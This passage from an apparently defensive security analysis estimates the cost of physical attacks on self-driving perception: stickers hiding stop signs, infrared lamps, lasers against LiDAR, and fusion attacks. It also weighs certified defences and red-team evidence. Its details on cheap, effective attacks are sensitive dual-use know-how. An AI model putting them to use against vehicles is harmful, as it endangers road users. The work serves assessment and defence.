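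Attacks that use visible light have similar limits. *SlowPerception* (2024) describes an attack that projects patterns into the scene to slow a vehicle's perception. It depends on the brightness of the surroundings and on a suitable surface. In *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms*, Nguyen, Lee and Husain (2026) projected false lane lines in front of small research cars and caused large steering errors.

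Some attacks need almost no development. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) bought flashing emergency lights online and fitted them to a Honda Civic. They filmed the car with the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and ran the footage through open-source detectors. With the lights off, the detectors recognised the car with confidence above 0.9. With the lights on, the confidence of three detectors fluctuated and fell below 0.4 in some frames, which could make a driving system fail to detect the car. The effect occurred mainly in the dark. Feldman and colleagues didn't have Tesla's software, so the price of the lights can't yet be taken as the cost of attacking a Tesla.

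In April 2024, Chakraborty and Chen estimated that a laser rig for attacking LiDAR costs $10,000. They described the rig as hard to carry and visible to everyone on the street. Their estimate does not apply to the 2025 result in which a laser made objects vanish from the LiDAR data of a vehicle moving at 60 km/h, because it predates that experiment and refers to earlier equipment.

| Attack | Published price | Source | Where researchers tried it |
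|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | "Low", no dollar figure | Chakraborty and Chen, April 2024 | Review of earlier papers |
| Patch on a sign | "Low-cost", no dollar figure | Wang and colleagues, February 2025 | Four production cars, 5 mph, bright sun |
| Visible-light projection | "High", no dollar figure | Chakraborty and Chen, April 2024 | Later tests on small research cars and in simulators |
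| Laser against LiDAR | About $10,000 | Chakraborty and Chen, April 2024 | No conditions given with the price |
| Radar spoofing | No price or rating | Chakraborty and Chen, April 2024 | In the review's scope, but not among its eight kinds |
| Infrared projector | Tens of thousands of dollars | Zimmer and colleagues, February 2026 | Not tested, named as the costly alternative |
| Infrared laser | Thousands of dollars | Zimmer and colleagues, February 2026 | Earlier work by others |
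| Infrared lamp and film | Under $50 | Zimmer and colleagues, February 2026 | Research models, about 1,000 lux outdoors, up to 30 km/h |
| Electromagnetic interference | "Medium", no dollar figure | Chakraborty and Chen, April 2024 | Review of earlier papers |
| Flashing emergency lights | Ordinary goods from an online shop | Feldman and colleagues, May 2025 | Footage from seven driver-assistance cameras, open-source detectors |

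A developer can't compare a cost rating such as "low" with an adversary's budget. A $5 poster and a $150 poster might both get that rating, but a prankster with $100 can afford only the first.

### The first ranking

Chakraborty and Chen rank physical attacks on automated vehicles by how likely someone is to use them in real life, in what they call the first quantitative risk assessment of these attacks. To compare the eight kinds of attack in their review of 56 papers, they listed seven properties that would affect an attacker's choice: required knowledge, effectiveness, robustness to changing conditions, ease of deployment, stealth, cost, and whether researchers had tested the attack on a single component, in simulation or on a whole vehicle. Their first scores use only ease of deployment, stealth and cost.

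Each of the three factors gets a value of 1, 2/3 or 1/3, where 1 is best for the attacker, so a cheap attack has a cost value of 1 in the table. The score is the product of the three values.

| Kind of attack | Deployment | Stealth | Cost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Patch | 1 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Camouflage | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| Shaped object | 1 | 1 | 1/3 | 0.33 |
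| Electromagnetic interference | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0.07 |
| Projected light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Laser or infrared light | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |
| Sound | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.04 |

For a patch, the calculation is 1 × 2/3 × 1 = 0.67. The second factor is 2/3 because the patch's pattern looks odd, whereas a printed photograph could pass for an advertisement.

Chakraborty and Chen present the score as a probability that an attacker will use the attack, and multiply because they treat the properties as independent. Strictly, even if the properties are independent, both in general and among the attacks that people use, the formula should be

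$$P(A \mid R_1,\dots,R_n) = \frac{\prod_{i=1}^{n} P(A \mid R_i)}{P(A)^{\,n-1}}$$

where $A$ is the event that someone uses the attack and $R_i$ are its properties. They leave out the denominator. If $P(A)$ is the same for all eight kinds, the order stays the same, but a score of 1 does not mean that an attack is certain.

The scores depend more on the inputs than on the formula. Chakraborty and Chen chose all the inputs by their own judgement and say that real values would require a user study. Changing one input can reorder the ranking. For example, if shaped objects were cheap instead of expensive, their score would rise from 0.33 to 1 and tie with printed images.

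The infrared lamp shows how quickly such inputs go out of date. The ranking puts laser and infrared light last, with the worst value on all three properties. A set-up that costs under $50, takes less than a minute to deploy and emits light that people can't see should get a cost value of 1 and at least 2/3 on the other two. The resulting score of 0.44 or more is at least twelve times the original and matches camouflage. A single score for a whole kind of attack describes a typical example, but the cost claim depends on the cheapest example.

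The score also doesn't rank attacks by price, since cost is only one of its three factors, and it omits effectiveness. Printed images rank first, although Chakraborty and Chen note that they deceive models that rely solely on cameras. A $5 poster that never fools the vehicle in question should not affect the cost floor.

Later assessments have ranked attacks in other ways, and two of them also lack prices. Kühr and colleagues applied the ISO/SAE 21434 ratings to 35 papers on camera attacks and reached nearly the opposite order from Chakraborty and Chen, rating projector attacks as high risk and printed images and stickers as low or medium. Much of the difference comes from the attacker's knowledge, which Kühr and colleagues included and Chakraborty and Chen left for later. Several of the printed attacks assumed full knowledge of the victim's model, which lowered their feasibility ratings,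 while the projector attacks needed none. Ratings based on the original papers' assumptions can be too low, since the stickers that worked on one production car in Wang and colleagues' tests were developed without any knowledge of that car.

*Risk Assessment and Threat Modeling for safe autonomous driving technology* (2025) uses DREAD, a scheme that averages scores for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. "Adversarial visual input" scores 3, 4, 4, 4 and 4, an average of 3.8, slightly more than the 3.6 for physical tampering with a control unit. None of the five scores measures what the attack costs, so the result can help a developer choose what to fix first but can't support a claim about cost.

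### Stickers on four production cars

Wang and colleagues measured how often attacks succeed on cars that people can buy, which the price lists don't show. They chose the only three published sticker attacks whose inventors had shown in physical tests that the stickers could hide a sign from a model they weren't developed on. None of the inventors had released their code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with the inventors' advice. On the original research models, two of the rebuilt attacks succeeded about as often as reported (60.5% against a reported 63.5%, and 98.7% against 98.8%). The third succeeded more often, at 84.5% against a reported 60.5%. Poor copying is therefore unlikely to explain the failures on real cars.

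The researchers made six stickers for a stop sign and six for a 25 mph speed limit sign by developing each of the three attacks on two public models. One of the four cars could display only stop signs, two could display only speed limits, and one could display both, which gave five pairs of car and sign. When the signs had no stickers, every car displayed the signs it supported in every run.

Only two of the 30 combinations worked, and both targeted stop signs on the car that could display both stop signs and speed limit signs. The same six attack designs failed on speed limit signs with that car.

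The published success rates poorly predicted which attacks would work. One of the two successful stickers used the method with the lowest reported rate on unfamiliar models, 18.9%. The method with the highest rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported fooling a commercial vehicle with it.

The signs stood on the roof of a car park, where no map would list them, so the test measured the cameras alone. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that any brand they tested combines its sign camera with other sources.

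They estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, which is probably too high. The figure counts the total sales of five brands, but they tested cars from only four and listed a fifth to keep the manufacturers anonymous. Without the fifth brand, the share would be between about 19% and 30%, depending on which brand it was. The estimate also assumes that all of a brand's models recognise signs in the same way.

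### Why remembered signs are harder to hide

Because three of the four cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it, an attack has to succeed at every moment to hide a real sign and only once to plant a false one. Wang and colleagues turned this into formulas. Divide the approach to the sign into $m$ periods, each just long enough for the car to detect and store a sign, and let the attack succeed in each with probability $x$. If the periods are independent, the attacker's chances are

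$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m \qquad\qquad P_{\text{fake}} = 1 - (1-x)^m$$

With $x = 0.5$ and five periods, hiding works 3% of the time and faking 97%.

An average over all camera frames doesn't show this difference. In tests on a research model that the attacker knew, one sticker fooled the detector in 57% of frames on average, but in only 10% of frames between five and ten metres from the sign. A car that remembers the signs it detects would usually have stored the sign at that distance, and the calculated chance of hiding it fell to 6.6%. On models that the attacker didn't know, the three attacks fooled the detector in 39% of frames on average, but their average chance of hiding the sign was 13%.

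One of the three methods can also plant a false sign. On unfamiliar research models, its calculated chance of success was 64% for planting a sign and 12% for hiding a real one. An attacker would therefore need about 1.6 attempts on average to plant a sign and about eight to hide one, so hiding would cost about five times as much if each attempt costs the same. Wang and colleagues tested only hiding on the production cars.

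Memory also changes which development work is worth paying for. A refinement from an earlier paper raised the share of frames in which a false sign appeared by about 22%, but once memory is included, it raised the chance of planting the sign only from 98% to 100%. An attacker who skips the refinement lowers $K$ and succeeds almost as often, so an assessor should not count it as a necessary cost of the attack.

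The formulas don't cover relabelling, where the car reads a stop sign as something else. The attack has to work when the car is farthest from the sign if the car keeps its first reading, or at the end of the approach if later readings replace it. Nobody outside the manufacturers knows which rule each car follows.

### Cost per success

Leaving out one-off costs, the cost per success is $c/p$, where $c$ is the cost of one attempt and $p$ is the probability that it succeeds. If one attempt with a sticker costs $50, the overall success rate of 6.67% gives $750 per success. That is the correct average for someone who picks a car, a sign and a sticker at random before each attempt, which no real attacker would do.

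For the vulnerable car's stop sign and a sticker that works, the cost is $50. With three successes in three runs, the true success rate could still be as low as about 37%, which would raise the cost to $136. For the other cars, $p$ may be zero, in which case these stickers would never succeed, however much an attacker spent. The $750 figure is therefore far too high for the vulnerable car and may be far too low for the other three.

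An attacker who knows the target's car model but not which sticker works on it can try the six stickers in random order. Two of them work on the vulnerable car's stop sign, so he needs 7/3 attempts on average, or about $117. On any of the other four pairs of car and sign, he spends $300 trying all six without success. A developer should report the success rates for each car model, sign and attack separately, because averaging them before calculating the cost makes a vulnerable model look several times more expensive to attack than it is.

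The failures are also limited evidence of resistance. For each of the four resistant pairs, the car displayed the sign in all 18 runs. If the six stickers were equally effective, their success rate would be below about 15% at 95% confidence. But they may differ, and a sticker that works 40% of the time would still have a 22% chance of failing all three of its runs.

The attacker also pays for a sticker only once, however many cars pass it. If it stays up for 60 days on a road where 20 cars of the vulnerable model pass each day, its $50 is spread over 1,200 cars, or about four cents each. For an attacker who doesn't care which car he affects, $c$ is the cost of putting the sticker up and $N$ is the number of cars that miss the sign. For the criminal group waiting for one lorry, each pass matters separately, and a failure may use up the group's only chance.

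### What low speeds leave out

Researchers ran most of these tests at low speed for safety. If a car remembers the signs it detects, higher speed makes it easier to hide a sign and harder to fake one. Suppose a car can detect a sign from 50 metres and needs one second to store it. The car would take about 22 seconds to reach the sign at 5 mph, the speed of the rooftop tests, and less than four seconds at 30 mph.

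| | 5 mph | 30 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Hide a sign, with a 90% chance in each second | 9% | 68% |
| Fake a sign, with a 20% chance in each second | 99% | 56% |

A slow test gives the car many more chances to see a sign, so it can make hiding a real sign look harder than it would be on the road, and it makes a false sign attack look too easy. This calculation suggests that the stickers that hid the stop sign from one car at 5 mph had already passed a demanding test, and that the 28 failures are weaker evidence about 30 mph than they seem. It leaves out motion blur, which could help either the attacker or the car.

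Zimmer and colleagues drove past signs at 10 and 30 km/h with their own camera on the rear-view mirror, and their attacks fooled between 80% and 99% of frames. For hiding a sign at 30 km/h, the rate was 86% over an approach that began 30 metres away and lasted 3.6 seconds. If a production car needed one second to store a sign, and each one-second period were independent, an attack with that rate would hide the sign on about 57% of passes, so the attacker would need fewer than two attempts per success. If the car needed only a tenth of a second, the same assumption would give a 0.4% chance, or about 260 attempts per success. Wang and colleagues found that one second is enough for a car to store a sign, but did not find the shortest time that would be enough. Real frames are not independent, so the true number of attempts probably lies between the two estimates.

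Nguyen and colleagues ran their cars at 1 to 2 metres per second, with one camera, in controlled light and without any defences. The false lane lines stayed on for eight seconds, during which a car covered 8 to 16 metres. At 50 km/h, a car crosses that distance in about one second. To last eight seconds at that speed, a projection would have to cover about 110 metres of road, and the price of a projector that lights a few metres is little help in estimating the cost of lighting that much.

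### Closed loops and simulators

In a frame-by-frame test, the model's output doesn't affect the images it receives next. On the road, the vehicle steers in response to each image, which changes the next one, and it can recover from an error or make it worse. A "closed-loop" test includes this feedback. Nguyen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which attacks made more than 70% of detections fail but had no effect on the behaviour of the complete driving system.

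The errors can also accumulate. Sun and colleagues tested their lead car on 39 simulated routes. On 34 of them (87%), the victim drove normally and obeyed traffic rules but arrived at a place the attacker had chosen. The lead car tracked the victim with a rear camera and changed the picture on its screen when the victim didn't turn as intended. They also tried the method on a small model car. They used research driving systems that rely mainly on cameras, so the result does not show that a commercial robotaxi would follow the lead car.

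At an 87% success rate, the attack takes an average of 1.15 attempts per success, but the simulation leaves out the cost of each attempt. On a street, the attacker would have to find the victim, stay directly in front of it for the whole journey and start again if another car pulled in between. The stronger version of the attack also requires the victim's model or a similar one, which Sun and colleagues assume the attacker can get once he knows the make of the car. For a proprietary system, getting the model could be the largest cost in $K$, or it could be impossible for him.

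Cost also limits what researchers can measure. *SlowPerception* used simulators instead of a real vehicle "due to cost and safety considerations". An automated vehicle, a closed track and a safety driver can cost far more than a projector, so a university team may know how to carry out an attack but not how often it works. The developer already has the vehicle and the track, so it can measure $p$ more cheaply than anyone else.

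Until the developer has done so, an assessor should set $p$ to 1 for any attack that has worked on a comparable system. The cost per success is then $c$, the lowest value consistent with the demonstration. If the total is still above the adversary budget, the missing measurement doesn't affect the comparison. If it is below, the developer can test the attack on the vehicle at road speed and in the relevant light, and replace the 1 with the measured success rate. The infrared lamp attack needs less than $50 of equipment, which every adversary in the profile table can afford, so the developer would have to show how often it works on that vehicle after dark.

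## Testing whether a cheaper attack exists

The prices in the previous section are upper bounds on the cost floor, and an assessor needs a lower bound at least as high as the threshold. If $c_1, \dots, c_n$ are the costs of the known working attacks and $C^*$ is the cost floor, then

$$C^* \le \min(c_1, \dots, c_n)$$

Finding a new attack can lower the upper bound on $C^*$, the cost of the cheapest attack, but it can't raise that bound or provide a lower bound $L \le C^*$.

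Cryptographers have the same gap, but they can point to decades of failed attacks on an unchanged target. A vehicle developer needs another source for $L$, which might be physics, a mathematical proof, testers' failed attempts, or an unclaimed reward. Developers also often argue that several sensors are harder to deceive than one.

### Physical limits

Physics also limits attacks that nobody has invented yet. Suppose a camera has 1,920 pixels across a 60-degree view, or 32 pixels per degree. At 50 metres, a stop sign 75 cm wide fills about 27 pixels, and a sticker 5 cm wide fills fewer than two. Two pixels can show a colour but are too few to show a pattern, so an attacker who relies on a pattern at that distance needs a bigger sticker.

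This limits the print's area, but a bigger print costs only a few dollars more. It is also easier to notice, which matters to an adversary who is afraid of being caught but much less to the prankster.

An attack that uses light needs a stronger lamp in brighter daylight. Zimmer and colleagues tested their infrared lamp outdoors at about 1,000 lux, and a sunny afternoon can reach 25,000. If the light needed rises in proportion, the attacker needs a lamp 25 times as strong. Even if that raised the price of a $50 set-up to $1,250, he could avoid the expense by waiting until dusk.

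Light from a lamp spreads out, so an attacker needs four times the power to reach twice as far. A laser beam spreads much less, and Sato and colleagues deceived a LiDAR from 110 metres away. Khan and colleagues list humidity, dust and sunlight as factors that weaken an infrared laser beam and blur its pattern when it is aimed at a camera from 10 to 100 metres. Too much power saturates the sensor and can make the detector less confident, so the attacker has to stay between a minimum and a maximum power.

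Automotive cameras reportedly have filters that block wavelengths above roughly 700 nanometres, so an attacker who uses light that people can't see, at 830 to 980 nanometres, needs far more power. Zimmer and colleagues found that many vehicle cameras still detect infrared, so a developer should measure the filter on its own camera. If the filter passes a thousandth of the light, the attacker needs a thousand times the power, and each further tenfold cut in transmitted light raises the required power tenfold. Like a longer cryptographic key, a denser filter makes this one attack harder, but the attacker can switch to visible light or a sticker. Filters protect a LiDAR less, since an attacker can use the same wavelength that the LiDAR has to receive.

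A laser attack also needs a line of sight to the sensor. This rules out an attacker who stays at home, but most roadsides have a window, parked car or hedge from which someone could see the traffic.

Physical limits are reliable, but they are measured in watts, metres and square centimetres, and meeting them is often cheap. They support a cost claim mainly when the adversary can't meet them. For example, a group that must not be seen can't put up a two-metre poster in daylight, however little the poster costs.

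### Certified patch defences

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch of a stated size, whatever its content or position, can change a classifier's prediction on a given image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2022) introduced a widely used method that masks parts of the image and checks whether the prediction changes.

Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied the method to photographs of German traffic signs. They used 36 square masks, placed so that any patch of the stated size lies completely under at least one of them. The software then works as follows:

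1. It classifies 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the majority and adds every other mask to it, one at a time.
3. If the minority answer survives every second mask, the software returns it. Otherwise it returns the majority answer.

To certify a clean picture, the developer checks that the classifier labels it correctly under all 666 pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Suppose an attacker then puts a patch on a certified sign. One of the masks hides the patch completely and leaves only clean picture visible, so the label under that mask is correct and stays correct whatever second mask the software adds. If another mask gives a wrong label, the second round rejects it, because adding the mask that hides the patch restores the correct label. This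 argument holds for any patch pattern, including one that nobody has designed yet.

The proof applies only to pictures that pass the check. With an ordinarily trained network, 4.8% of 2,000 test pictures passed. In a smaller network, a single mask over the centre of the sign hid the digits, which raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and none of the 651 speed limit signs passed. Saxena and colleagues then trained the larger network on masked pictures, which raised the share that passed to 60.0%. With the defence running, accuracy on clean pictures fell from 96.1% to 93.7%.

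Results on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, are similar. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports a certified accuracy of 62.1% for PatchCleanser against a patch covering 2% of the picture. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) claims 75.5% with a single round of masks, but its voting rule needs checking before anyone relies on that figure. In its set-up, exactly six masks hide any patch. The software returns a label that gets exactly six votes or, if there is none, the majority label. If a seventh mask hides enough of the patch, the correct label gets seven votes, and the attacker's label can win as the majority.

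Even a sound proof leaves several kinds of attack uncovered:

- **Larger patches.** The 2.4% patch in the traffic sign tests corresponds to a sticker about 12 cm wide on a 75 cm sign that fills the picture. In the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, the certified accuracy of PatchCleanser fell from 66.4% for a 1% patch to 59.0% for a 3% patch, and to almost zero when the patch was more than half as wide as the picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) found a similar fall for a method that only warns of a patch.
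- **Two patches.** Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, explain that recovering from two patches in this way takes four masks at a time. With 36 masks, that makes 82,251 combinations instead of 666.
- **Changes to the whole sign.** A coloured film or a projected image can alter every pixel, and no mask can hide that without hiding the sign.
- **Signs without a certificate.** With 60% certified, the attacker can choose his sign from the other 40%.

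A car on the road can't tell whether the sign ahead is clean. Zhou and colleagues prove that earlier masking methods can't certify a picture that already contains a successful patch. The software would still label a certified sign correctly, but the car couldn't confirm this at the time. The method Zhou and colleagues propose can certify 35.1% of ImageNet pictures that contain a patch 16 pixels wide.

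Computing time is another obstacle. A car has to find signs in a whole scene, which takes more work than classifying a cropped picture. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *AdROD* that ObjectSeeker, a certified method for object detectors, took 96.6 times as long to run as the undefended detector. Their detector handled 66.9 frames per second on the kind of computer used in vehicles. At that ratio, ObjectSeeker would process about 0.7 frames per second, and a car at 50 km/h would travel 20 metres between frames.

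A certificate rules out one group of attacks but doesn't establish what the others cost. If a sign is certified against 12 cm patches, no 12 cm patch will work, whatever the attacker spends. But if a 15 cm patch works, the minimum attack cost is still the price of a sticker.

### What sixty failures show

Developers can also hire a red team, a group that attacks the vehicle on their behalf. If $n$ independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate $p$ that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

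$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

By the rule of three, if an attack fails in all 60 trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is about 5%. At that rate, a sticker left on a stop sign can still cause a missed stop every day.

The rule also assumes that future attempts will resemble past ones, which is false for an attacker who learns from his failures. Suppose 1% of the designs a team might try would work on the car. There is a 55% chance that sixty random designs would all fail, and the team would then correctly report that at most about 5% of such designs work. An attacker who buys a car of that model and keeps trying needs about 100 designs on average to find one that works. After that he uses only that design, so the 5% bound doesn't limit his success rate.

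Sixty failed attempts may also be much weaker evidence than sixty independent failures. If a team prints sixty variations of the same idea, and the idea doesn't suit the car, the result is closer to one failure than to sixty.

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993) proposed a better unit in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*. Engineers describe a machine's reliability by how long it runs before it fails. They suggested describing security by how much effort attackers spend before they succeed, and called their own proposal tentative. In the simplest version, each month of expert work has the same chance of producing a break. If the average effort needed is $m$, an attacker who spends effort $x$ succeeds with probability

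$$P(x) = 1 - e^{-x/m}$$

When a red team has spent effort $T$ without success, the rule of three gives $m \ge T/3$ at 95% confidence. The table applies this to the criminal group, which has one expert for six months, at the earlier assumed cost of $12,000 per month of expert work.

| Red-team effort without success | Labour cost | Highest plausible chance that the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 expert-months | $144,000 | 78% |
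| 60 expert-months | $720,000 | 26% |
| 120 expert-months | $1.44 million | 14% |
| 350 expert-months | $4.2 million | 5% |

After a year of failed attacks by the red team, the group could still have up to a 78% chance of finding one that works. To lower that bound to 5%, the red team has to put in about 58 times the adversary's effort without success. This is the rule of three again, with each attempt as long as the adversary's whole project.

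In *A Quantitative Model of the Security Intrusion Process Based on Attacker Behavior*, Jonsson and Olovsson (1997) tested the constant-rate model with data from students at a Swedish university, who attacked an ordinary computer network and recorded their working time. They divided the process into three phases. In the learning phase, attackers rarely succeed because they know too little. In the standard phase, they try known methods and succeed fairly often. In the innovative phase, they have run out of known methods and must invent new ones, so successes become rare again. The times between break-ins during the standard phase fitted the constant-rate model.

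This supports the calculation for attackers who work through known methods. A carmaker with a competent red team will already have dealt with most of those methods, so the cost claim depends mainly on the innovative phase, where the experiment offers little support for a constant rate. A new idea can also change the rate abruptly, as the attack on SIKE did after years of public evaluation. The table's figures are therefore best read as the chance of success for a team of similar people with similar ideas.

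An assessor can get stronger evidence by asking for several teams that don't share methods and giving each team the model, the source code and a car. A team that starts out knowing more than the adversary usually needs less effort to get the same result, so its failure to find a cheaper attack is stronger evidence that none exists.

### Attackers who know the defence

Red teams also have to deal with the vehicle's defences, many of which work against existing attacks but fail against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers that a leading conference had just accepted. Attackers usually improve a pattern by following the gradient, which shows how each pixel affects the model's output. Seven of the nine defences mainly made this gradient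 hard to compute and left the weakness in place. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

Developers who tested their own defences against adaptive attacks still missed attacks that worked. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences, most of which the inventors had already tested this way. In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020) easily broke two earlier patch defences, including one that smooths out areas with sharp changes in colour.

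Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, tested eleven patch defences on software that detects people. They used 94 patches and 94,000 images, and scored each defence by average precision, which accounts for both missed people and false alarms. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. SAC, which finds patches and blanks them out, was among the easiest to defeat.

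SAC also did badly against some patches that were merely unfamiliar. It scored between 52 and 70 on five kinds of patch but only 4 on a sixth, so a developer who tested only the first five would have missed the weakness. After Zheng and colleagues retrained SAC on a wider collection that didn't include the sixth kind, it scored 71 on that kind.

PAD, which relies on a large image-segmentation model, mostly withstood adaptive attacks. But it needs about 30 seconds per image, during which a car at 50 km/h travels more than 400 metres. In tests with printed patches, it sometimes misidentified people as patches. Zheng and colleagues attribute its resistance to the difficulty of computing gradients through such a complex model. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke similarly protected defences, so PAD could also fail if someone finds another way to optimise the patch.

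The two certified methods in the comparison scored about 69 on one detector with a single patch. The best uncertified method scored 87, and the detector scored 32 with no defence. A developer has to choose between a higher score that an adaptive attacker may be able to eliminate and a lower score with a guarantee that holds only for a stated number and size of patches.

In *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested defences on the perception model of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. They digitally altered the image of the car ahead in recorded video and measured the error in its estimated distance. For cars less than 20 metres away, the strongest attack caused an average error of 34.45 metres, making the cars seem much farther away than they were. Blurring the image reduced the error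 to 25.57 metres. An attacker who knows about the blur can still use the same pattern and expect at least that much error.

Another defence randomly resized and padded the images. It cut the error at close range to 5.04 metres. At 60 to 80 metres, the attack alone had caused an error of 8.49 metres, but with the defence the error was about 21 metres in the other direction. Random noise had barely affected the undefended model, but with the defence it led to an error of 24 metres. Chen and colleagues ran these tests on video, so the results don't show how the car would have braked.

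Wu and colleagues designed AdROD to keep attackers from knowing which model they have to fool. It generates new versions of the detector from random numbers for every frame and combines their results. With ten versions, a published attack on stop signs succeeded in 19.5% of frames instead of 72.8%. The strongest attacker they consider knows everything about the system except those random numbers, which is a sensible assumption for a product that thousands of people will own.

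Running ten versions all the time reduced the speed from 66.9 to 5.4 frames per second, so Wu and colleagues also built a mode that activates them only when a tracked object suddenly disappears. This mode ran at 13.9 frames per second under attack, and in outdoor tests the attacks succeeded in 5.8% of frames. It works only if the detector has already detected the object, so a patch that hid a stop sign from the moment it came into view would never trigger the defence. Such a patch may be hard to make, because the three attacks they examined took effect only at close range, but an adaptive attacker would try to make one.

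An assessor should not count a defence towards the claimed attack cost until people who know how it works have spent at least the adversary's budget trying to get around it. A defence tested only against older attacks may raise the cost for someone who copies them, but those tests provide little evidence about the cost for someone who designs a new attack.

### Rewards for a break

A public reward could reach people outside the red team that the developer hired. Schechter (2004), in his doctoral thesis *Computer Security Strength and Risk*, proposed measuring a product's security by the market price of a new vulnerability. The developer raises a reward until someone claims it. The claimed amount is an upper bound on the cost of finding a flaw, and the lower amounts that nobody accepted are evidence for a lower bound.

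The lower bound holds only if capable people have heard of the offer, trust the developer to pay, have no better use for their discovery, and are able to try. This approach works fairly well for software and electronics. In January 2024, at its first Pwn2Own Automotive contest, the Zero Day Initiative paid about $1.3 million for 49 previously unknown flaws in chargers, entertainment systems and other vehicle electronics. Entrants could buy the same parts and prepare at home.

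A person who wants to show that a sticker hides a stop sign at 50 km/h needs a car, a closed road and somebody to drive. If the reward is $R$, the cost of trying is $K$ and the chance of success is $q$, trying pays only if

$$qR > K$$

Suppose the developer offers a $100,000 reward and a serious attempt costs $60,000. A team that estimates its chance of success at 30% would expect to win $30,000 on average, half of what the attempt costs, so it would not try. The unclaimed reward would then show only that an attempt costs such a team more than $30,000, and would not support a claim of $100,000.

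The criminal group could find the attack worthwhile even when every honest researcher has decided against it, because the group may gain more than $100,000 from robbing lorries and doesn't need a closed road.

A developer can make an unclaimed reward more informative by reducing $K$, for example by lending entrants a car, opening a test track for a week and paying part of their costs even if they fail. The rules would also have to define a break, such as a car passing the stop line on at least half of ten runs. Otherwise, the developer and the entrant would argue about whether a sign that flickered on the dashboard counted. Each entrant should also log hours and equipment, since logs of failed attempts can go into the effort calculation above.

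### Whether several sensors add up the cost

Developers often expect the cost of deceiving a vehicle with a camera and a LiDAR to be the sum of the costs of deceiving each sensor. Suppose hiding an obstacle from the camera costs $12,050, like the first patch, and hiding it from the LiDAR costs $82,000. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, an attacker who needs both methods pays $94,050. This is almost eight times the cost of the camera attack but only 15% more than the LiDAR attack, and the criminal group with $100,000 can still afford it.

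The sum is also only one of the candidates for the cheapest attack:

$$C^*_{\text{fused}} \le \min\left(C_{\text{camera}} + C_{\text{LiDAR}} + C_{\text{timing}},\; C_{\text{object}},\; C_{\text{one sensor}}\right)$$

$C_{\text{timing}}$ is the cost of coordinating two attacks, $C_{\text{object}}$ is the cost of a single object that deceives both sensors, and $C_{\text{one sensor}}$ is the cost of deceiving only one sensor in a way that the fusion software accepts. If $C_{\text{object}}$ or $C_{\text{one sensor}}$ is lower than $C_{\text{timing}}$, the cost of attacking the system is not the sum of the costs of attacking each sensor.

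A single object can deceive both camera and LiDAR. In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) shaped objects such as traffic cones so that neither sensor's software detected them. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time across the objects and fusion methods they tested. They 3D-printed one of these objects and recorded it with a real camera and a real LiDAR, but tested collisions in a simulator, where a vehicle running Baidu's Apollo driving software hit the object every time. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*, Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) used recorded driving data to show that an object on a car's roof could hide the whole car from a camera–LiDAR detector. They traced most of the effect to the camera side.

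*Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) extends attacks to radar, describing objects that interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once. The work included tests in simulation and in the physical world.

An attacker may also need to deceive only one sensor. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Fusion Is Not Enough*, used a patch to attack only the camera input of six camera–LiDAR models. Overall detection accuracy fell from 0.824 to 0.353, in tests that relied mainly on recorded driving data. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked only the LiDAR data by adding false points. They placed the points in the same direction as a real car but at a different distance, so the two sensors appeared to agree on a car in the wrong place.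 These attacks were simulated, but other researchers have shown that lasers can plant false points.

The least developed of the three options is to attack both sensors with separate, coordinated signals. Khan and colleagues describe an attack that projects an infrared image of a pedestrian at the camera while planting matching points in the LiDAR data. The two signals must be synchronized to within 10 to 50 milliseconds, during which a car at 60 km/h moves 17 to 83 cm. The attacker also has to know roughly how the sensors are mounted relative to each other.

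The researchers tested the idea without emitting any light. They pasted pedestrians into recorded camera images and inserted artificial points at the matching places in the LiDAR recordings. This method can show whether fusion software would accept two consistent false signals, but not what it would cost to produce them at the roadside, so $C_{\text{timing}}$ remains unknown.

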